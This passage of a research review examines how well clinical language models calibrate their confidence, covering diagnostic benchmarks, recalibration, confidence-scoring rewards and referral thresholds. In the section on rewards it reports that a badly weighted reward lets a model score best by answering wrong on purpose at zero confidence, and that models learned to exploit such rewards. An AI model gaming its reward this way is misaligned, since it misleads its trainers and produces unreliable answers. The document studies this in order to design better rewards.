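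The ratings alone can't show whether this happens, because respondents to a script concordance item rate how much a finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis, not how likely the diagnosis is. The labels at the ends of the scale also vary between tests, with +2 meaning "certain or almost certain" in some and "much more likely" in others. A finding that raises the chance of a disease from 5% to 30% should get a high rating under the second label but not under the first.

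### Updating on notes from an emergency department

The newer *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) allows a closer comparison because it includes two models from late 2025 with and without extended reasoning. It has 194 cases made from the notes of real emergency patients, and each case has three to five possible diagnoses. The model receives new evidence in steps. At each step, it rates the evidence's effect from −2 to +2 and ranks the diagnoses again. The test has 787 rated items.

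Two emergency physicians rated every item independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. To avoid treating a near miss like a reversal, the researchers measured agreement between model and physicians with a weighted kappa. If the physicians rate an item $p$ and the model rates it $m$, the penalty is $|p-m|/4$. Kappa compares the average penalty with the average that chance alone would produce:

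$$\text{kappa} = 1 - \frac{\text{average penalty}}{\text{average penalty by chance}}$$

When the physicians gave +2, a rating of +1 has a penalty of 0.25 and a rating of −2 has a penalty of 1. Kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The table's ranking column shows the rank correlation with the physicians' order of diagnoses, averaged over all steps.

| Model | Kappa for ratings | Ranking | Final diagnosis right | Ratings other than 0 |
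|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.677 | 0.646 | 69.6% | 354 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.676 | 0.638 | 70.1% | 323 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.662 | 0.636 | 63.4% | 418 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 0.652 | 0.591 | 64.2% | 737 |

Extended reasoning made no significant difference to GPT-5.2's ratings or rankings. It made Claude's rankings significantly worse, and Claude changed its assessment of a diagnosis far more often. Claude's ratings also became less consistent with its rankings. When Claude rated a finding as evidence for or against a diagnosis, that diagnosis moved up or down its ranking accordingly 97.1% of the time without extended reasoning and 87.4% with it.

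Claude behaved much like the earlier reasoning models that McCoy and colleagues studied, but GPT-5.2 made slightly fewer changes when it reasoned. Claude's extra changes were not all mistakes. Its kappa fell by only 0.01, so many of the new ratings were probably no further from the physicians' ratings than a rating of 0 would have been.

When Mehandru and colleagues also gave the models a physician's written explanation at each step, GPT-5.2 Thinking's kappa rose to 0.796. They suggest that the models know enough medicine but struggle to update their beliefs. However, some explanations reveal the answer, such as one in which the physician calls pulmonary embolism the least likely diagnosis. Receiving the evidence in stages did not seem to hurt the final diagnosis, which GPT-5.2 Thinking got right in 70.1% of cases, compared with 61.9% when it received everything at once.

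### Diagnostic tests where the model beat physicians

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) reach a much more favourable view of reasoning models in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in *Science*. They gave o1-preview 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 52%. On five cases about treatment decisions, its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians who used conventional resources. On six older diagnostic cases, it also scored higher than physicians, but the difference was not statistically significant.

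Two physicians judged lists of diagnoses for 76 real patients at a Boston hospital, without knowing the source of each list. This test used the full o1 model. The table shows how often each source's lists contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
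| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest on arrival, when the record held the least information. This counts against the idea that reasoning models fail whenever information is incomplete. But the lead over the first physician at that stage comes from nine patients, and the model worked from notes staff had already written. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang (2026) in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that models integrate information well once a physician has curated it, but can't examine a patient or notice hesitation in a voice.

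A long list of diagnoses is more likely to contain the right one, but it may not show how sure the model is of any entry. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd argues that scoring a model on whether its list contains the right diagnosis favours the model most when there is little information to narrow the list. allenlimd also notes that five of the six experiments compared the model with physicians from earlier studies.

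#### Probabilities before and after a test

In one experiment, Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview five primary care cases and asked for the probability of a disease before and after a test result. An expert panel had set reference values from the medical literature, and 553 practitioners had answered the same cases in an earlier study.

These questions have numerical answers that follow from Bayes' rule. In an invented case, a disease has a 10% probability before the test. The test is positive in 80% of patients with the disease and in 10% of those without it. After a positive result, the probability is

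$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.10} = 0.47$$

Someone who answered 90% would be badly overconfident, but on a script concordance scale both answers might earn the same rating.

Overall, o1-preview was only modestly more accurate than GPT-4, a direct-answer model. It was much better than both GPT-4 and the practitioners at estimating, after a test result, the probability of heart disease caused by poor blood supply. The practitioners' estimates varied far more than either model's. Some of that variation is expected, because the 553 practitioners differ in training and experience, while each model is a single system.

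This is the closest the study comes to measuring calibration, and it found little benefit or harm from reasoning. Five cases are too few to estimate a calibration curve. The references are also estimates, and the test does not measure how often o1-preview's own diagnoses were right at a given confidence.

#### Twenty-one models at the start of a case

A study of 21 models by Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, seems to contradict the *Science* results. The models worked through 29 published cases in stages, from age, sex and symptoms to examination findings and laboratory results. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had the full information, but failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses.

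The two studies used different grading criteria. Brodeur and colleagues gave credit if the list contained the true diagnosis or a close one. The Mass General Brigham researchers had medical students judge whether the list as a whole was appropriate.

The 80% figure probably reflects strict marking. The study's main score, PrIME-LLM, combines accuracy in five areas. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes it as the normalised area of a polygon, so weakness in one area pulls down the whole score. If $a_1, \dots, a_5$ are the accuracies, with $a_6 = a_1$, and a perfect model scores 1, the area is

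$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} a_i\,a_{i+1}$$

If a model had an accuracy of 0.2 on lists of diagnoses and 1 on everything else, its score would be (0.2 + 0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.68. GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored 0.78, which would be impossible if the lists were marked the same way in both figures. The score must therefore include partial credit for many of the lists that count as failures, unless its area is normalised in some other way.

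*LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks* found that reasoning models did better than the other models, but calls the improvement incremental. The reported results do not include the models' confidence. They are still relevant to confidence, because when a model leaves plausible diseases off its early list, a clinician cannot tell from the list that those diseases remain possible.

### Do these tests measure calibration?

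A model will naturally be wrong and overconfident on questions written to mislead it. Kim and colleagues accept that doctors are unlikely to encounter the situations in mARC-QA, so we can't use its results to judge how well calibrated a model would be across a hospital's patients. The decision to seek more information also depends on the consequences of delay as well as the probability of a diagnosis. The physicians had no confidence scores, so they may have been overconfident on these questions too.

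Good average calibration can hide a group of patients for whom confidence is badly wrong. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to every diagnosis and is right for 90% of 980 ordinary patients but only 50% of 20 patients with misleading symptoms.

| Patients | Confidence | Accuracy | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 ordinary | 90% | 90% | 98 |
| 20 misleading | 90% | 50% | 10 |
| All 1,000 | 90% | 89.2% | 108 |

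Overall, the model is overconfident by less than one point, but it gives half of the 20 unusual patients a wrong diagnosis at 90% confidence. A rule that sends low-confidence answers to a doctor would catch none of these errors. mARC-QA supports the claim that groups like this can exist, at least for models from around the end of 2024 and when confidence is measured by agreement.

Panel scoring has a different weakness. It rewards agreement with experts even when the experts are wrong. It also rewards caution for its own sake. Lubarsky and colleagues calculated that answering 0 to every item would score 52–53% on each of their three tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored no higher, at 52.1%, although the tests differ. A low score therefore doesn't prove overconfidence, and the ranking of models in McCoy and colleagues' study is weak evidence of which is best calibrated. The reaction to irrelevant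 findings is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the scoring formula, though it does depend on the panel being right that the findings were irrelevant.

Comparing closely related models avoids much of the problem, since both answer the same questions and are marked the same way. University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) reports that some changes meant to improve reasoning increased overconfidence. The paired comparisons support a weaker claim. DeepSeek-R1 was barely more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 on misleading questions, and GPT-5.2 updated its diagnoses equally well with and without extended reasoning. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did clearly worse with reasoning, and only in ranking the diagnoses.

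## Correcting the confidence and deciding when to refer to a clinician

Overconfidence does less harm if a hospital knows the size of the error. If answers with 95% confidence are right 90% of the time, a program can display 90% instead. Recalibration applies this correction to every level of confidence. It leaves the model unchanged, so it also works for commercial models whose weights the hospital can't access. Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Either way, the hospital must still decide how low the confidence has to be before a clinician takes over.

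### Fitting a curve from confidence to accuracy

To recalibrate a model, one gives it clinical questions with known answers, records its confidence $c$ and whether each answer is right, and fits a curve $g(c)$ that predicts accuracy from confidence. A separate set of questions then tests the curve. Platt scaling, a common method, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

$$g(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ac+b)}}$$

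For example, with $a = 10$ and $b = -7.3$, a stated confidence of 95% becomes 90%, and 80% becomes 67%. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases instead of a smooth curve.

Recalibration can lower the ECE by removing the gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. It can't change the AUROC if the recalibration curve $g$ is strictly increasing. The AUROC depends only on which answer in each pair has the higher confidence, and if $c_i > c_j$, then $g(c_i) > g(c_j)$. For example, if a wrong answer's confidence drops from 95% to 90% and a right answer's drops from 80% to 67%, the wrong answer still ranks higher. The flat steps of an isotonic curve can turn some ordered pairs into ties, which may change the AUROC slightly.

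A curve fitted in one specialty can fail in another because the same stated confidence may correspond to different accuracies. Suppose, for illustration, that answers at 95% confidence are right 97% of the time in dermatology and 83% of the time in preventive medicine. A curve fitted to equal numbers of both would change 95% to 90%. The model would then look perfectly calibrated overall but be underconfident by 7 points in dermatology and overconfident by 7 in preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues found that calibration error varied about threefold between specialties, and they warn that pooled figures can hide such risks.

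Fitting a separate curve for each specialty would help, but each specialty needs enough questions, because small samples can distort a curve as they do the ECE. The hospital would also have to refit the curve after a model update or prompt change, since both can alter the model's stated confidence.

### Recalibration and hallucination detection on medical images

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* compares recalibration with changes to the prompt. It tested eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on questions about medical images, mostly radiology. Most of the models were small, general-purpose and not trained for reasoning, so the results may not apply to large reasoning models.

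All eight models were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by agreement among 20 answers. Larger models were more accurate in some families but not reliably better calibrated. No prompting strategy consistently improved calibration. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped little or not at all, and it made the output 20 to 50 times longer when the models otherwise gave only a short answer. Asking for several candidate answers with a confidence for each reduced the error in stated confidence, but much less than recalibration did.

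The table shows the average ECE of stated confidence for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Closed questions have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, and open questions need a free-text answer.

| Question type | Before recalibration | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.243 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Open | 0.419 | 0.042 | 0.035 |

The researchers fitted and tested the curves on different parts of the same pooled questions, so the table shows how well recalibration works when new questions resemble the old ones. The remaining error also depends on how it is measured. When each bin held the same number of answers, Platt scaling left an error of about 0.10 for both question types.

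To improve the AUROC, the researchers added information that the confidence did not contain. Their hallucination score $h$ estimates whether an answer comes from the image or from the model's general expectations. The model answers ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered copy, and a program compares the two spreads of answers. A version of Platt scaling then combines this score with the confidence:

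$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ac + bh + d)}}$$

The fitted $b$ was never positive, so a higher hallucination score could lower the corrected confidence but never raise it. Two answers with the same stated confidence can get different corrected scores, so the correction can change how answers rank. The AUROC rose by 5.3 points on average over all models and both types of confidence, and by 10.1 points for stated confidence on open questions. For InternVL3-8B, it rose from 0.614 to 0.742 on open questions.

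The results on closed questions were mixed, and the AUROC for LLaVA-NeXT-7B's stated confidence fell slightly, from 0.558 to 0.547. The correction reached nearly its full benefit with only 100–200 labelled examples, but it required 20 extra answers per question. It worked about equally well whichever of the three image sets the researchers used to fit it, but all three mainly contain radiology images, so this is weak evidence that it would work in another specialty.

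### Rewards that score confidence

Recalibration can't add information that a model's stated confidence lacks. If a model states 100% for every answer, the best recalibration curve only replaces each 100% with the model's overall accuracy. Training that rewards only correct answers can produce such a model.

Let $y$ be the outcome (1 or 0) as before, $q$ the stated confidence and $p$ the true probability that the answer is right. If the reward is just $y$, its expected value is $p$ whatever the model states for $q$. The model therefore gains nothing by stating an accurate confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty:

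$$\text{reward} = y - (q - y)^2$$

With probability $p$ the answer is right and the reward is $1 - (1-q)^2$. Otherwise the reward is $-q^2$. The expected reward is therefore

$$p\,[1 - (1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is 0 when $q = p$ and negative otherwise, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.49 if the model states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

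With only the Brier penalty and no reward for correctness, a model could earn the maximum by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that adding a reward for correctness prevents this only if the penalty's weight is at most 1. At a weight of 2, an answer with a 40% chance of being right, given with 40% confidence, earns −0.08 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0. In their experiments on general reasoning and mathematics questions, models learned to exploit badly designed rewards on some questions.

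#### Results on general questions

Damani and colleagues trained a base model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The last two columns show averages over six other question sets, none of them medical.

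| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After correctness-only training, the ECE equalled the error rate and the AUROC was at chance, as they would be for a model that always stated 100% confidence. The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets the calibration error was still 0.21, so the model had only partly learned a general ability to judge its answers.

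This test also shows that reasoning about uncertainty improved calibration, but much less than the reward did. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they stopped the Brier-trained model from writing such an analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

Yoon and colleagues found good calibration in larger reasoning models whose published training methods do not necessarily include a confidence reward. The model rewarded only for correctness here is a harder case because it started from a small base model and never had to state its confidence during training.

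#### Results on medical questions

In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the same reward on medical images. They trained two small models on SLAKE, a set of radiology questions, and tested them on 1,061 further SLAKE questions and 4,584 questions from six other medical image sets. The trained models' figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Training | Accuracy, SLAKE | AUROC, SLAKE | AUROC, other sets |
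|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | None | 44.3% | 0.579 | 0.696 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Correctness only | 63.9% | 0.535 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Correctness and Brier | 60.8% | 0.822 | 0.613 |
| MedGemma 1.5-4B | None | 47.8% | 0.615 | 0.590 |
| MedGemma 1.5-4B | Correctness only | 67.7% | 0.506 | 0.502 |
| MedGemma 1.5-4B | Correctness and Brier | 65.7% | 0.771 | 0.601 |

The Brier penalty made stated confidence much more informative on SLAKE, but most of the benefit disappeared on the other sets. On those sets, Qwen3-VL-2B separated right from wrong answers better before this training than after it. The penalty also lowered accuracy on SLAKE by 2 to 3 points. The derivation shows that the penalty doesn't change which answer is best, but it doesn't guarantee that a small model will learn to answer and to state its confidence equally well. DCPO, a method that uses separate training signals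 for confidence and reasoning, avoided this loss of accuracy and reached AUROCs of 0.789 and 0.752 on SLAKE.

Xie and colleagues propose leaving the correctness-trained model unchanged and fitting a separate estimator to its hidden states. This raised the AUROC to about 0.95 on SLAKE for both models, so the hidden states contained information about correctness that the stated confidence didn't reflect. But on the other sets the AUROC was only 0.666 and 0.647. On one of them, agreement among eight answers did about as well as the estimator and needed no fitting, though it required eight answers per question.

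A reward can include confidence without encouraging calibration. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical images with a reward that adds the confidence $C$ for a right answer and subtracts $0.5\,C$ for a wrong one. Here $C$ is the average token probability of the answer. The expected value of this part of the reward is

$$pC - 0.5(1-p)C = (1.5p - 0.5)\,C$$

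This rises with $C$ whenever $p$ is above one third, so an answer with a 40% chance of being right scores highest at 100% confidence. The results fit this calculation. The model's calibration errors on three question sets were 0.115, 0.202 and 0.290, lower than those of the six models Du and colleagues compared it with. But a model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would have had errors of about 0.127, 0.233 and 0.311, so the low errors may mostly reflect the model's higher accuracy. Du and colleagues don't report results for a version trained without the confidence term, which would show what that term contributed.

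Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, used a Brier-based score for ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The model answered each training question ten times, and the share of right answers became the target for its stated confidence. It also saw versions with a black image or changed options, so that it could learn to be less confident when evidence was missing. These are the results for MedGemma-4B, which trained on 4,000 questions from OmniMedVQA:

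| Test set | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 80.5% | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.4% | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 |

The ECE was worst where accuracy was furthest from 50%. This is probably because the training score includes an extra term that pulls every confidence towards 50% to prevent extreme values. The published weights are 0.2 for the Brier term and 0.8 for the extra term. If these were the only two terms, the best confidence for an answer with probability $p$ of being right would be $0.2p + 0.4$, so an answer with a 90% chance of being right would get 58%. On OmniMedVQA, an increasing curve fitted afterwards could correct this compression and keep the excellent AUROC. On MedXpertQA, which contains the hardest questions, the AUROC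 stayed at chance, and no increasing curve would raise it.

Developers have tried other rewards. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) trains a model to state its confidence in an answer it has already given, using a logarithmic score that penalises confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this reward to a clinical decision model and describes it as a bet, in which the model gains most from a confident right answer and loses most from a confident wrong one. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines the confidence a model states in its reasoning with the confidence in its answer, and uses both in training.

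### A rule for referral

A hospital can decide when to refer by comparing two costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$, referral to a clinician costs $R$, and a right answer costs nothing. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it costs $(1-p)L$ on average. This is less than the cost of referral when

$$p > 1 - \frac{R}{L}$$

If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a referral ($L = 20R$), the threshold is 95%. It is 80% for a minor complaint with $L = 5R$ and 99% for a possible heart attack with $L = 100R$.

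The rule works only if the confidence is accurate near the threshold. Suppose only 90% of a model's answers are right when its confidence is just above 95%. Each of these answers then costs $0.10 \times 20R = 2R$ on average, twice the cost of referral. The model should refer these cases, but under the rule it answers them.

A low average calibration error doesn't rule out this mistake, because the affected answers may be a small part of the total. Training with a Brier penalty may not prevent it either, because stating 95% when the true probability is 90% lowers the expected reward by only $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. Tan and colleagues tested an alternative reward that gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. With that reward, the same overstatement would lower the expected reward by about 0.019, nearly eight times as much. In their experiments, rewards like this tended to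 make models less confident than the other rewards did, which may be a reasonable bias where errors are harmful.

Checking calibration near the threshold takes many cases. Among 100 answers at 95% confidence, a perfectly calibrated model could easily get from 91 to 99 right, so a hospital would need several hundred such answers to reliably detect the 5-point gap in the example.

The rule also assumes that referral always leads to the right answer. If clinicians are wrong in a share $e$ of referred cases, the expected loss from referral is $R + eL$ and the threshold falls to $1 - R/L - e$. With $L = 20R$ and an error rate of 3%, the threshold is 92%. Clinicians may make more errors on the difficult cases that a model refers, so their average error rate could understate $e$.

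If errors and referrals have the same consequences in every case, the hospital can use test cases to find the raw confidence above which answers are right often enough, without fitting a full recalibration curve. A curve is more useful when the consequences differ between cases, because the corrected confidence can be compared with each case's threshold. Other signals can trigger a referral, such as an unusually long reasoning trace or a conformal set with more than one diagnosis. A search for further evidence could come before the referral if it costs less than a clinician's time.

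### Fewer errors and more withheld answers

A higher threshold prevents confident errors but also withholds right answers. Boie and colleagues discuss this trade-off, although they write that "lowering" the threshold reduces confident errors when they must mean raising it. In an invented example, a well-calibrated model answers 1,000 questions. It gives 99% confidence to 500 answers, 96% to 200, 90% to 200 and 70% to 100. With $L = 20R$, the results are:

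| Threshold | Cases referred | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 63 | 0 | 1,260R |
| 80% | 100 | 33 | 70 | 760R |
| 95% | 300 | 13 | 250 | 560R |
| 98% | 500 | 5 | 442 | 600R |
| Refer everything | 1,000 | 0 | 937 | 1,000R |

The total cost is lowest at 95%, as the rule predicts. Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% withholds nine right answers for each error it prevents. Raising it from 95% to 98% withholds 24 right answers per error prevented, which is no longer worthwhile at these costs.

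Recalibration helps the hospital choose the right row of such a table, but it can't improve the rows. Preventing more errors with the same number of referrals requires a confidence measure that ranks correct answers above wrong ones more reliably. Senoglu and colleagues simulated a system that sends low-confidence answers for review, and it caught a larger share of errors with their fine-tuned models than with the other methods at every threshold. However, lower confidence overall also leads to more referrals at a given threshold, which may explain part of this advantage. Comparing the methods at the same number of referrals would be fairer.

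Displaying the confidence leaves the decision to the reader, so its benefit depends on how people respond. Boie and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues in which expressions of uncertainty reduced users' overreliance on a language model's answers. They treat this as indirect support for the idea that a model that flags its doubts may be preferable to a more accurate one that is confidently wrong. But a warning that makes people less likely to follow any answer, right or wrong, would also lead them to reject correct advice. To test the benefit, researchers would need to measure how often clinicians or patients accept right answers and reject wrong ones, with and without the confidence displayed.
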